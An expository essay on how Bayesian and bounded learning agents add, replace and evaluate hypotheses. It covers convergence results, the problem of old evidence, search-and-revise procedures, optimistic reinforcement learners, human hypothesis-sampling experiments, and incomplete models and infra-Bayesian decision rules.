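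The theorem holds for every hypothesis and posterior scheme that stays within the limits. Once the true hypothesis is on the list, the completed agent measure strongly merges with that hypothesis with probability 1. The agent's own forecast for the next observation always matches the completed measure's, so the agent weakly merges with the truth. Its beliefs about more distant events can differ, because they depend only on the current list, whereas the completed measure also reflects theories that will be added later. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the agent strongly merges too, but they have not proved this, even for forecasts two steps ahead.

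The exceptional sequences still depend on the scheme. This suggests that the theories people will think of after any possible evidence are settled in advance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they invent theories freely. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge this tension, and reply that even a standard agent's exceptions depend on its theories and priors.

Merger also concerns the agent's forecasts, not which theory it believes. After its single bet, each new theory in the example makes the same predictions as the fair-coin theory, so later tosses can't provide evidence for one over the other. The agent can therefore forecast correctly while still assigning a sizeable probability to a false theory.

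### Should a newcomer get credit for old evidence?

The preferred repair gives general relativity no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers takes the opposite view in *The Problem of Old Evidence*, published on Bayesian Spectacles. He quotes the philosophers Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann, who write that most physicists thought the anomaly in Mercury's orbit substantially supported the theory, perhaps more than the 1919 eclipse observations did.

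Wagenmakers argues that the order of events is irrelevant. Suppose Einstein had published first, and astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit five years later without noticing its relevance to his theory. Physicists would then have been in the same position as in 1915, with a theory and some data whose connection nobody had yet seen. Wagenmakers blames the people who overlook such connections, not Bayesian reasoning.

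He also thinks it matters whether the model had access to the outcome, not whether the scientist did. If a suspected cheat rolled four sixes in seven throws yesterday, it is still reasonable to ask how probable that was with a fair die (about 0.016) and with one that lands on six half the time (about 0.27). Similarly, someone can test a weather forecaster on last year's weather, as long as the forecaster doesn't know what happened.

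This criterion excludes the newcomers in the coin example, because each contains a record of the tosses. It admits general relativity if Einstein did not build the anomaly into the theory. But the agent needs a way to tell these cases apart, and it can't make a theorist forget the data. If the theory is a computer program, the agent can use a simplicity penalty to detect a copied record. The penalty would cut the first newcomer's posterior from 99.8 percent to a third.

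On a forecasting platform, participants earn points for predicting events. A newcomer could claim that they would have answered every resolved question correctly. If the organizers gave points for this, the newcomer would overtake participants who had risked points before the answers were known. The organizers cannot measure a person's complexity and penalize the claim accordingly, so they can credit only predictions on open questions. To rank newcomers alongside veterans, they could give each newcomer the crowd's score on the old questions. Sterkenburg and de Heide do something similar with theories.

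Ignoring old data discards useful evidence. In the earlier example, the old data raised theory N's probability from 6 percent to 65 percent. Under the forward-looking rule, N starts at 6 percent, and only new data can raise that figure. A theory of gravitation would gain support later, but a theory about a single past event, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs, might never get comparable new evidence.

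The budget version allows a compromise because it limits newcomers' posteriors but lets the agent set them however it likes within those limits. With a budget of 1 and a cap of 0.7, theory N could enter at 65 percent on the strength of the old data, leaving 35 percent of the budget for all later theories. The older theories would keep at least 3.5 percent of their grain, so if one of them were true, the agent would lose less than five extra bits in total because of the newcomers. The counterexample therefore shows that unlimited credit for old evidence is unsafe, but it doesn't show that newcomers should get none.

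### Judging priors by where they lead

Sterkenburg and de Heide use convergence to test a rule for adding theories. Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, uses it more broadly, to constrain priors. Subjective Bayesians require only that priors be coherent, and objective Bayesians also want them to be as even as possible. Lin's "convergentist Bayesianism" instead requires posteriors to converge to the truth as evidence accumulates, then works backwards through conditionalization to find which priors meet that requirement. He traces the approach to work in the 1960s by the statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Shimony's demand that every serious hypothesis have a chance of acceptance is a related requirement on posteriors.

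Lin's simplest example concerns whether all ravens are black, assuming that a search would eventually turn up any exception. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.25 to all ravens being black and 0.75 to at least one exception. But its probabilities that the first exception will be the first raven, the second, the third and so on add up to only 0.5. As it sees more and more black ravens, its probability that all are black approaches 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 and never goes higher.

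This agent violates countable additivity, the axiom that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true is the sum of their probabilities. Traditional proofs of convergence assume the axiom, and critics object that it is too controversial to support such a strong conclusion. Lin reverses the argument, reasoning that if the agent ought to converge in the raven problem, its probabilities there must obey the axiom.

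In 1998, Persi Diaconis and Freedman published a theorem about an agent that estimates an unknown curve from noisy measurements, using models that approximate the curve by 1, 2, 4, 8 or more flat steps. Suppose the agent obeys countable additivity and spreads some probability throughout every model. For its posterior to concentrate around the true curve, whichever curve that is, the prior of the model with 2^k steps must shrink faster than 1/k! as k grows. Convergence thus requires a strong preference for simple models, which coherence alone does not require and an even prior would violate. Lin concludes that convergentism may be the only hope for a Bayesian foundation of machine learning. This conclusion goes well beyond the theorem, which covers one kind of curve-fitting, though Diaconis and Freedman proved a similar result for classification.

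Lin cites a guideline for new theories, from Bruno de Finetti and Savage, that recommends the retroactive method as long as the reassigned priors satisfy every correct norm. If coherence is the only norm, the guideline permits the priors that cause the failure in the coin example. A convergentist can add a norm that rules out those priors.

### How long is the long run?

The standard objection to guarantees of this kind is John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. An agent can believe anything for its first million observations and still converge to the truth afterwards.

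Lin replies that convergence norms apply to thought experiments. For example, someone who has seen an enormous number of ravens, all black, should be confident that all ravens are black. Nobody will ever see that many, but philosophers also learn from imagining brains in vats. Conditionalization links an agent's posteriors in the imagined case to its priors today, so a norm for the imagined case also constrains those priors.

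However, the constraint can be very loose. Suppose two agents both assign a probability proportional to 1/(n(n + 1)) to the nth raven being the first that isn't black. One starts with a probability of 0.5 that all ravens are black, and the other starts with one in a billion. Both converge, but the first agent's probability passes 0.9 after nine black ravens and the second's after about nine billion. Lin warns against inferring from a long-run result that an agent is already close to the truth.

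Almost-uniform convergence is a stronger kind of convergence. It means that, after excluding a set of sequences with as small a probability as we like, there is a fixed time for each level of accuracy by which the agent reaches it on all the remaining sequences. Ordinary convergence implies this if the probabilities are countably additive, but can hold without it if they aren't. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) disproves a 2021 theorem that was supposed to identify exactly when almost-uniform convergence holds.

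The forward-looking agent does better than the objection suggests, because its bound on total loss applies at every finite time. Suppose the true theory enters with a share of 1 percent when the reserve is 0.2. The agent's grain of truth is then at least 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, so its total loss from that point on never exceeds the true theory's by more than seven bits. By a standard inequality relating this loss to forecast errors, the expected number of tosses on which the agent's probability is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 240. The bound doesn't determine when those errors happen, so they could all come when a decision depends on the forecast.

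The bound also holds only once somebody has formulated the true theory, and it assumes that the agent keeps every theory it has added, as it must in Sterkenburg and de Heide's model.

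## How can an agent that holds only a few theories replace them well?

An agent with little memory can't keep every theory it adds, so it has to replace old ones. If it can hold only one or two at a time, its success depends on which theories it tries next and what evidence it uses to compare them.

### One current theory and one challenger

Laskey (1992), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, studied an agent that would like to average the forecasts of many models, as a standard Bayesian does, but can compute with only two at a time. Her "search and revise" procedure repeats four steps:

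1. Forecast the next observation with the current model.
2. Before seeing that observation, draw an alternative model at random from a fixed set.
3. After the observation, multiply each of the two models' priors by the likelihood it gives to all the data so far.
4. Switch to the alternative if its product is higher. Otherwise keep the current model.

A model's prior times its likelihood is proportional to its posterior, so the agent picks the more probable of the two models by comparing these products, without computing P(data), which would require summing over every model in the set.

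Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the agent gives each possibility a prior of one third. Ten tosses give seven heads:

| Model | Likelihood of the tosses | Prior × likelihood | Posterior of a full Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.000075 | 0.000025 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00033 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.0022 | 0.00074 | 68% |

If the agent holds the 0.3 model and has drawn 0.5 as the alternative, it switches, because the product for 0.5 is 13 times as high. If it then draws 0.7, it will switch again after the eleventh toss, because the product for 0.7 will be 3.2 times that for 0.5 if the coin lands heads and 1.4 times if it lands tails. After ten tosses, an agent that averaged all three models would give heads a probability of 0.63, while Laskey's agent gives 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on which model it holds.

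Laskey proves that this agent's forecasts converge with probability 1 to those of the true model if the set of models is finite and includes the true one, and if the search draws every model infinitely often. The proof relies on each model's posterior converging to a limit. Because there are finitely many models, those with the highest limit have higher posteriors than all the others from some point on. Once the agent draws one of these models after that point, it will always hold one of them, and their forecasts all converge to the true model's. Each model can have adjustable parameters that the agent estimates from data, which makes the restriction to a finite set milder.

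The agent needs to draw the true model more than once, because a single draw might follow an unlucky run of tosses and lose the comparison. The chance of drawing it may shrink over time, but not too fast. If the chance at step t is 1/t, the agent will keep returning to the true model forever, but if it is 1/t², the expected total number of draws is less than two.

The search can depend on the data in any way that meets this condition. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's counterexample, theories built from past tosses kept displacing the true one. That can't continue forever with Laskey's agent, because it fixes its models and their priors before the data arrive, and the data affect only the order in which it considers the models.

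If the search mostly draws models similar to the current one, the agent behaves much like Kuhn's scientists. It makes small repairs for a long time while anomalies accumulate. Then it happens to draw a distant model that explains the anomalies, switches to it, and starts making small repairs to the new model. Theories built only to fit the anomalies usually lose because their priors are low.

The theorem gives no indication of how long this takes. If the agent draws uniformly from a million models, it needs a million steps on average to first draw the true one. Laskey notes that real forecasters can't wait forever and need diagnostics, such as her earlier measure of surprise, that use the current model's failures to suggest what to try next. If no model is true, the agent normally settles on the one closest to the truth, as a full Bayesian does, and has the same trouble noticing that this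 model is also wrong.

### The cost of forgetting

Search and revise saves computation but not memory. Each time the agent draws an alternative model, it has to compute that model's likelihood for the entire past, so it must store every observation that any model might need. Laskey doubts that a single reasoner could do this and thinks the procedure suits a population better. Each forecaster in the population keeps a running score for one model, and the agent follows one forecaster while interviewing another at each step.

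In one variant for a lone agent, the agent compares its current model with one alternative over a trial of fixed length, using only the data from that trial. It keeps the winner and draws a new alternative for the next trial.

This agent can drop the correct model at any time. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and the agent compares the 0.7 and 0.5 models over ten tosses, with equal priors. The 0.5 model wins if there are six heads or fewer, which happens 35 percent of the time. That chance is the same in every such comparison, even if the agent has already held the correct model through a thousand trials. The agent therefore never converges, although it may hold good models most of the time.

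Longer trials reduce the risk. With a hundred tosses, the 0.5 model wins only about 2 percent of the time. But longer trials also leave the agent using a bad first model for longer, so Laskey suggests starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them. She expected some schedule like this to make the forecasts converge, but left the proof for later. She adds that forgetting can help if the world is slowly changing and no model in the set stays right for long.

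In the cases discussed earlier, deleting a true theory was a serious risk because the agent could not get it back. In both of Laskey's procedures, a dropped model returns to the pool and may be drawn again. This helps if the agent has kept all the data, because it will eventually settle permanently on a true model that returns. If the agent has forgotten the data, it has to test the model from scratch in every trial.

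### A working set of laws

*Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that also chooses actions, and whose theories are made up of laws. A law predicts some features of the next observation from what the agent has seen and what it does. In the paper's example, an agent learns that walking from its office to the kitchen takes it to the coffee machine. It may start with rival laws, such as one predicting that the same walk ends on the street, and it rules these out by taking the walk.

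New laws arrive one at a time, with a probability that combines simplicity and evidence:

Pr(law suggested) = Pr(law considered | earlier suggestions) × Pr(law true | evidence)

The probability of considering a law is 2^(−K), as in Solomonoff's prior, but K is now the length of the law's shortest description given the earlier suggestions. A small variation on a familiar law is therefore much easier to think of than an unfamiliar law. Suppose a variation takes 5 extra bits to describe and has a probability of 0.001 of being true, while an unrelated law takes 20 bits and has a probability of 0.9. The variation is still about 36 times as likely to be suggested next. Sunehag and Hutter include this dependence because they expect it of any practical way of generating ideas. The dependence also means a community can spend a long time on variations of a bad idea.

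The agent never calculates these probabilities, which describe an ideal process of invention. The agent has beliefs about laws that nobody has suggested only in that ideal process. Sunehag and Hutter use this account to answer the problem of old evidence. Mercury's orbit made general relativity more plausible, so someone was more likely to propose the theory and others were more likely to think it worth testing.

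When an observation contradicts a law, the agent removes that law from its working set. It combines the remaining laws into complete environments, each of which predicts everything that would follow from any course of action. Then it picks the environment in which it could earn the most reward and follows the best plan for that environment. If an observation contradicts the chosen environment, the agent picks again from those that remain, using the same criterion.

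This optimism lets the agent succeed with a false theory. Suppose the true environment is in the working set, and the agent acts on a false one that no observation ever contradicts. The agent then receives all the reward it expected from the false environment. No environment in the set, including the true one, allows more reward, so the agent could not have done better.

### Why the number of laws limits the errors

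Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, turn this argument into a bound for environments without randomness. The agent can do worse than the best available plan only if its chosen environment predicted a reward that does not arrive. The missing reward contradicts that environment and therefore at least one of its laws. The agent can remove each law from the working set only once, so the number of laws limits the number of contradictions.

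Suppose the world has 20 features, each fixed forever at zero or one. There are more than a million possible environments, but 40 laws, one for each value of each feature, are enough to build them all. Each environment uses 20 of these laws, so observations can contradict at most the other 20. An agent that rejected whole environments one at a time might have to reject over a million.

Because the agent discounts future rewards, a limit on contradictions also limits its errors. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and loses 10 percent of its value with each step of delay. Rewards more than 22 steps away are then worth less than 1 in total. The agent's plan can therefore fall short of the best one by more than 1 only during the 22 steps before a contradiction. With 20 contradictions, this can happen in at most 440 steps over the agent's whole life.

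The bound applies only once the true environment is in the working set. For an infinite list of environments, Sunehag and Hutter give the agent a budget that grows over time. Their result is for an agent that maximizes only its next reward. This agent counts the steps at which its environments predict different rewards for the action it has chosen, and adds the next environment on the list only when this count is below the budget. If the budget grows more slowly than time, and also limits how many environments the agent has added, the share of steps with errors falls to zero.

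A budget that grows more slowly means fewer errors once the true environment has been introduced, but a longer wait before that happens. If the budget at step t is √t, the 500th environment on the list can't be introduced until about step 250,000. If it is log₂ t, the wait is longer than 10^150 steps.

In a random world, observations rarely contradict an environment outright, so the agent removes an environment when the probability it gives the observed history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability given by any remaining environment. If the list of n environments is fixed and includes the true one, the chance of ever removing the true one is at most z × (n − 1). Sunehag and Hutter give no comparable limit on the share of errors when the list keeps growing and the world is random.

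### The dangers of optimism

An optimistic agent explores because it assumes the best about whatever it has not tried. Suppose it knows that one option gives a reward between 0.7 and 0.8, and another gives between 0.2 and 0.85. It tries the second, because that one might be better. It ignores a third option that gives between 0 and 0.3, which an agent exploring only to reduce uncertainty might waste time on. Because it ignores such options, it may never refute a false theory about actions it has no reason to take.

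Some experiments are dangerous because they can't be undone. In Marcus Hutter's example, an agent must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to heaven (the highest reward forever) and which to hell (the lowest reward forever). The optimistic agent picks one on the assumption that it leads to heaven. If it is wrong, the error bound still holds, because the bound compares the agent's actions only with the best ones still available. All actions in hell are equally bad, so the agent makes no further errors there.

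Sunehag and Hutter suggest that a cautious agent could first discard every action that would be disastrous in some environment it still considers possible, then be optimistic about the rest. In the example, this rules out both actions, so the agent has to reconsider them. They stress that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in every possible world.

### Bringing back a theory that the evidence refuted

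Strict removal also means that an agent may discard a true law if it misreads one observation, and the 2015 agent only adds environments it has never held before. Yet scientists have sometimes revived theories they had rejected. Sunehag and Hutter explain that this can happen when strong new evidence for a theory leads scientists to suspect that the old observations against it were invalid or misinterpreted.

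For example, once the restaurant inspector suspects that the test strips are faulty, the hypothesis that the kitchen is clean becomes plausible again, even though she has learned nothing new about the kitchen.

When a law fails, an agent may therefore need to change the concepts it uses to describe its observations instead of removing the law. Sunehag and Hutter discuss this choice, but their agent's concepts stay fixed, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

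### How people search for hypotheses

People reason almost as Bayes' rule requires when someone gives them the possible hypotheses, but they make systematic errors when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman) explains the difference by supposing that people draw a small number of hypotheses at random, moving from one to the next. The sample would match the true posterior if the number of draws were unlimited, but a small sample depends heavily on the hypothesis the person started from.

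This explains why the wording of a question matters. If someone is asked how likely a patient is to have "an infection, such as flu", the typical example brings other common infections to mind, and their estimate rises. If the example were a rare tropical disease, they would think of other rare diseases, and their estimate could fall. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both effects in the same kind of experiment by changing how typical the examples were. The results only partly confirmed their predictions about time pressure and mental load.

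A learner can also follow Bayes' rule on average while holding a single hypothesis. In *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) propose that people keep their hypothesis while it predicts well and draw a new one from the posterior after a surprise. In one version, the chance of keeping a hypothesis equals the probability of the latest observation under that hypothesis.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such learners watching a coin, half think it is fair and half think it lands heads 80 percent of the time. When it lands heads, 250 of the first group and 400 of the second keep their hypothesis. The remaining 350 draw again from the posterior, which gives 38.5 percent to the fair coin and 61.5 percent to the biased one. About 385 learners now think the coin is fair and 615 think it is biased, the proportions that Bayes' rule requires. Bonawitz and colleagues asked adults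 and preschoolers for their beliefs repeatedly during two causal learning tasks, and the answers were consistent with this procedure of keeping or redrawing a hypothesis. The difficulty is that each learner who draws again needs all the past evidence and some way of sampling from the full posterior.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) proposes a learner that needs neither. The title comes from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared theorists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, replacing one plank at a time while standing on the others.

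The theory here is a diagram of which parts of a system cause which. Three parts allow 25 diagrams without loops, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281. The learner keeps one diagram and the evidence it has gathered since it last changed that diagram. After each new observation, it reconsiders a few links one at a time. For each link, it chooses an arrow in either direction or no arrow, and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. If the diagram has changed by the end, the learner discards the stored evidence, which can then affect later choices only through the new diagram.

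One parameter of the model, ω, controls how strongly the learner prefers the best option. Suppose that, given the evidence, the three options for a link have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With ω = 1, the learner chooses them with those probabilities. With ω = 6, it raises each probability to the sixth power before rescaling, so it picks the best option more than 98 percent of the time. With ω = 0, it ignores the evidence.

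In one experiment, 120 people recruited online studied ten devices, half with three components and half with four. They could switch any component on, hold it off or leave it free, and then see which free components lit up. Causes worked 75 or 90 percent of the time, and components sometimes lit up by themselves. People ran six tests on each smaller device and eight on each larger one. After every test they drew the whole diagram again without seeing their previous one, and their pay depended on a randomly chosen drawing.

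They got between 48 and 60 percent of the links right, depending on the type of device, where guessing would give 33 percent. Their successive drawings were much more alike than those of a learner who drew afresh from the posterior each time:

| Average number of links changed | Three components | Four components |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 1.69 |
| Neurath's ship, simulated | 0.50 | 0.55 |
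| Win-stay, lose-sample, simulated | 0.73 | 1.64 |
| Fresh draw from the posterior, simulated | 1.47 | 2.94 |
| Random diagram, simulated | 1.99 | 3.96 |

Win-stay, lose-sample comes closest to matching how many links people changed on average, but it does so by mixing no change with large jumps. People made small changes often and larger ones progressively less often, as Neurath's ship predicts. Inattentive people may also have raised the average, since those who scored well changed fewer links.

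In another experiment, 111 students studied three-component devices without knowing how reliable the causes were. They changed 0.73 links per test when their last diagram stayed on the screen and 1.02 when it disappeared, so part of the stability came from seeing the old diagram. Sampling a new diagram from the posterior each time would have changed 1.86. The students also predicted the result of each test, and their predictions followed their own current diagram slightly more closely than an average over all diagrams.

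Bramley and colleagues then fitted several models to 370 people from these two experiments and an earlier one. Neurath's ship had the best overall fit, but win-stay, lose-sample was the best model for the largest number of individuals:

| Model | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-sample | 102 |
| Neurath's ship | 85 |
| Link whatever lights up to whatever was switched on | 80 |
| Random small changes | 70 |
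| Full Bayesian updating | fewer than 30 |

The count for Neurath's ship may be too low. When Bramley and colleagues simulated learners who followed Neurath's ship, their method often classified those learners as making random small changes. The evidence that people hold one theory and revise it is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of revising it.

The experiments also show how a current theory can limit the evidence a learner looks for. People did worst on chains, in which A causes B and B causes C. Switching on A also lights up C, so many people added a direct arrow from A to C. To test that arrow, they had to switch on A while holding B off. But someone who has not yet drawn the arrows through B has no reason to hold B off.

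### The generator problem

All these agents need a generator, a process that supplies the next theory to try, and their guarantees assume that it can reach the true one. Laskey requires her search to draw every model infinitely often. Sunehag and Hutter require the true environment to be on the generator's list. Both are versions of realizability that require the truth to be among the theories the agent could ever produce, rather than among those it currently holds.

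The learner in Neurath's ship can add, remove or reverse any link between components, but it can't add a component. Such a learner could have revised every influence among the known planets, but it could not have proposed Neptune, as Le Verrier did. Bramley and colleagues deliberately leave out hidden causes and note that inferring them is a hard problem in its own right.

A learner may also be able to reach a theory in principle but not in practice. Suppose it has to change two links to reach the truth, and changing either one alone makes the data ten times less probable. A learner that accepts only improvements will never reach it. A learner that chooses probabilistically between changing a link and leaving it alone will make the first change about once in 11 attempts with ω = 1, but about once in a million with ω = 6. In two of the three experiments, the typical value of ω was 6 or higher.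 Such a strong preference for the best option helps a learner improve quickly, but can leave it stuck with a theory that no single change would improve.

An agent that judges its theories well still needs a good way to generate new ones. Fuchs and Hartmann (2024), in *Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents*, show that an agent with a limited set of theories can rank them exactly as an ideal agent would, provided it knows enough about what they predict. But all of those theories may be false. An observer will also find it hard to tell whether someone thinks a theory improbable or has never thought of it, since the person rarely proposes it in either case.

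Sunehag and Hutter defend the rationality of science against Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives. They argue that scientists need not have every theory in advance, as long as the right one will eventually occur to somebody and becomes more likely to do so as the evidence for it grows. This standard is sensible, but it assumes what Stanford doubts, that scientists are more likely to think of a new theory if it is true.

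A generator can respond to evidence by building hypotheses from it. *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation*, a poster on how people discover hidden rules about arrangements of cones, compares two methods. A top-down learner composes rules at random from a grammar, then checks them against what it has seen. A bottom-up learner builds a rule from the features and relationships it observes. The poster reports that the bottom-up method needs fewer samples and better accounts for people's guesses. However, because its hypotheses are built to fit some of the data, they need the same safeguards as any other theory built to fit known data.

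A generator that runs on a computer can't avoid the problem by covering every computable hypothesis because, as with Solomonoff's agent, the list has to include programs that run forever without giving an answer. If a search like Laskey's draws one of these as the alternative, the agent could wait forever for its likelihood. The agent therefore needs a time limit, which will also exclude some theories that would eventually have given an answer.

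## Can an agent learn from theories that describe only part of the world?

Part of the world may follow a simple rule even if a theory of the whole world would take far too long to compute. Suppose an agent observes an endless sequence of zeros and ones in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, as in 11 00 00 11 00. The odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one no program could generate. A person would soon notice the repetition and predict the even bits correctly. A standard Bayesian agent may fail to, because each of its hypotheses must also assign probabilities to the odd bits.

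Suppose 95 percent of the odd bits are ones, and the agent has two hypotheses. Under the first, the odd bits are fair coin tosses and every even bit repeats its predecessor. Under the second, every bit is independently a one with probability 0.95. After 100 pairs, 95 of them 11 and five 00, the likelihood of the second hypothesis is about 7 trillion times that of the first. When the next odd bit is a zero, the agent therefore gives a second zero a probability of only about 0.05, although every even bit so far has repeated its predecessor. The agent has rejected a true rule about the even bits because the hypothesis that contained it also included a bad guess about the odd bits. A hypothesis with a better guess would help here, but no list of computable guesses covers everything the odd bits might do.

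### A rule as a set of distributions

An incomplete model can include the rule without a guess about the odd bits. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents such a model as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. In the example of the repeated bits, the set contains every distribution that gives the rule a probability of 1. The odd bits are fair coin tosses under one of these distributions, always ones under another, and follow some uncomputable sequence under a third. The set is convex because a weighted average of any two members also gives the rule a probability of 1, and so belongs to the set. The agent does not assign probabilities to the members.

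This makes the model easy to refute but hard to confirm. Any data that break the rule have a likelihood of 0 under every member, so a single even bit that differs from its predecessor refutes the model, while an odd bit never can. Data that obey the rule may have a likelihood anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the member, so, as with the catch-all hypothesis, Bayes' theorem doesn't determine how much they support the model.

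An incomplete model can also be probabilistic. Suppose that, under the model, each even bit repeats the bit before it with probability 0.9. No finite sequence contradicts this model, but the agent can still test it statistically. If the model is true, the chance of 80 or fewer repeats in 100 pairs is about 2 in 1,000, however the odd bits behave. Kosoy gives the example of a faulty sensor that has three possible readings and shows one of them at random 30 percent of the time. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring.

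### Learning a rule by betting on it

Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models that meets a technical condition on updating, some forecaster learns every true model on the list. A model is true if the distribution that generates the data belongs to its set. For each true model, the distance between the forecasts and the model's updated set shrinks to zero with probability 1. In the example, the forecaster's probability that an even bit will repeat its predecessor approaches 1, both for the next pair and for a pair any fixed distance ahead. This holds even if an adversary chooses the odd bits after studying the forecaster's method.

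Several incomplete models can be true at once. For example, every even-numbered bit in a sequence might repeat the bit before it, and every tenth pair might be 11. The forecaster learns both rules, whereas a standard agent's hypotheses exclude one another and must share a fixed total probability.

The proof treats forecasts as prices and gives each model gamblers who bet on that model. Suppose the last odd bit was a one, and the forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 that the next bit is a one. A gambler pays 0.70 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the next bit is a one. If the rule is true, the gambler gains 0.30 and can make a similar profit on every even bit whose price is too low.

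The forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers cannot profit as a group, whatever happens next. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided the gamblers adjust their bets smoothly as prices change. The gamblers' limited budgets cap what the group can lose and therefore what any one gambler can win. If the others can lose at most 100 in total, the gambler who bets on repeated bits can gain at most 100. The gaps between the prices and 1 then add up to at most 100, however long the betting continues, so the prices must approach 1.

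The argument works only for convex sets, because only they guarantee a suitable bet. If a forecast lies outside a convex set, some bet at the forecaster's prices has a positive expected profit under every member of the set. Suppose instead that a model contained only two distributions, one giving a coin a 0.2 probability of landing heads and the other 0.8. At a price of 0.5, a bet on heads would lose money on average under the first and make money under the second, and a bet on tails would do the reverse.

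Kosoy's theorem shows that a forecaster exists without limiting how long it takes to learn or how much computation it needs.

### What Solomonoff's agent can miss

Solomonoff's agent holds every computable hypothesis, but it can still fail to learn that each even bit repeats the bit before it. Kusum recounts a 2011 proof of this by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. They chose the odd bits based on the agent's own forecasts so that its probability for the correct bit stayed below 1 by at least a fixed amount at infinitely many even bits. The agent's probabilities for zero and one can sum to less than 1, and rescaling them to sum to 1 solves the problem. The rescaled agent learns every computable rule that determines some of the bits. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether it also learns rules that give only probabilities for those bits.

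Kusum proves that Solomonoff's agent with a reflective oracle learns both kinds of rule. The usual argument compares the agent with a hypothesis that generates the whole sequence, but such a hypothesis may not exist here. Kusum instead constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the agent's own forecasts on the odd bits. Programs with access to the oracle can compute these forecasts, so the hypothesis is in the class that the agent dominates.

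The agent's total loss can therefore exceed that of the constructed hypothesis by only a fixed number of bits. The two make identical forecasts on the odd bits, so they lose the same amount there. The constructed hypothesis loses nothing on the even bits, so all the agent's loss there counts towards the limit. If the limit is 50 bits, the agent can give the correct even bit a probability of 0.5 or less at most 50 times.

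The result extends to rules that confine the probability of the next bit to a range. If K is the number of bits needed to describe the range and C is a constant that depends on the agent, then for any margin ε

expected number of forecasts outside the range by more than ε ≤ (K + C) × ln 2 / (2ε²)

The limit is about 1,730 forecasts when K + C is 50 and ε is 0.1, and it holds under every distribution that satisfies the rule. Kosoy's theorem covers more kinds of incomplete models but has no such limit. Kusum's result doesn't settle the open question about the ordinary rescaled agent, and no computer can run the version with the oracle.

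### Acting on the worst case

An agent that has to choose actions needs to decide what to do about the part of the world that its theories leave open. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, applies incomplete models to this problem. Each hypothesis is a set of possible environments. The agent has a prior over hypotheses but not over the environments within one. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight. The agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses:

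value of a policy = sum over hypotheses of prior × lowest expected reward under any environment in that hypothesis

Suppose the agent may bet on each bit, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or decline to bet. If its only hypothesis is that each even bit repeats the bit before it, it bets on every even bit and wins. It declines to bet on the odd bits because in the worst case it would lose every time. Now suppose it assigns a prior of 0.6 to that hypothesis and 0.4 to one that allows every possible sequence. Betting that the first even bit will repeat the bit before it has a value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent still bets. It would decline if the prior of the repeating rule were below 0.5.

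In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy explains why an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a complete description of its environment. A Bayesian agent can compute only with fairly simple distributions, so the agent is certain that the whole world is simple. But the real world contains the agent and perhaps others like it, and an agent can't contain a perfect model of itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the simple features of such a world without specifying the rest.

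An agent can learn from partial theories only if the real environment belongs to at least one set in its hypothesis space. A set that contains every environment always meets this condition but offers no guidance, so the agent also needs sets narrow enough to be useful. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes one useful kind of hypothesis. In each situation, such a hypothesis predicts something about the result of a single recommended action and leaves the results of all other actions open.

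The guarantee is also modest. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns and some standard of comparison. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), which studies repeated choices of this kind, uses the worst-case value of the true hypothesis as the standard. This is easier to meet than the best result possible in hindsight. In the betting example, the agent has to earn about 1 on each pair, but it doesn't have to profit from any pattern in the odd bits.

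### Updating without changing plans

An agent that conditionalizes each distribution in a set separately can abandon a good plan. In a variant of an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent chooses between two tickets. One wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of 2/3. The other wins if it is red or yellow, which might have a probability of only 1/3. The agent plans to take the black-or-yellow ticket.

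The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it conditions every distribution on this, the probability of black could be as low as 0, while the probability of red is at least 1/3. The agent would switch to the red-or-yellow ticket, although both tickets would have won if the ball had been yellow.

The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by still counting the outcomes that an observation rules out. For each distribution, the agent adds the reward it would have expected from those outcomes to a running total. If the urn contains b black balls, the black-or-yellow ticket now has a value of b/90 for black plus (60 − b)/90 for yellow, which is still 2/3. The other ticket has a value of 30/90 + (60 − b)/90, which could be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

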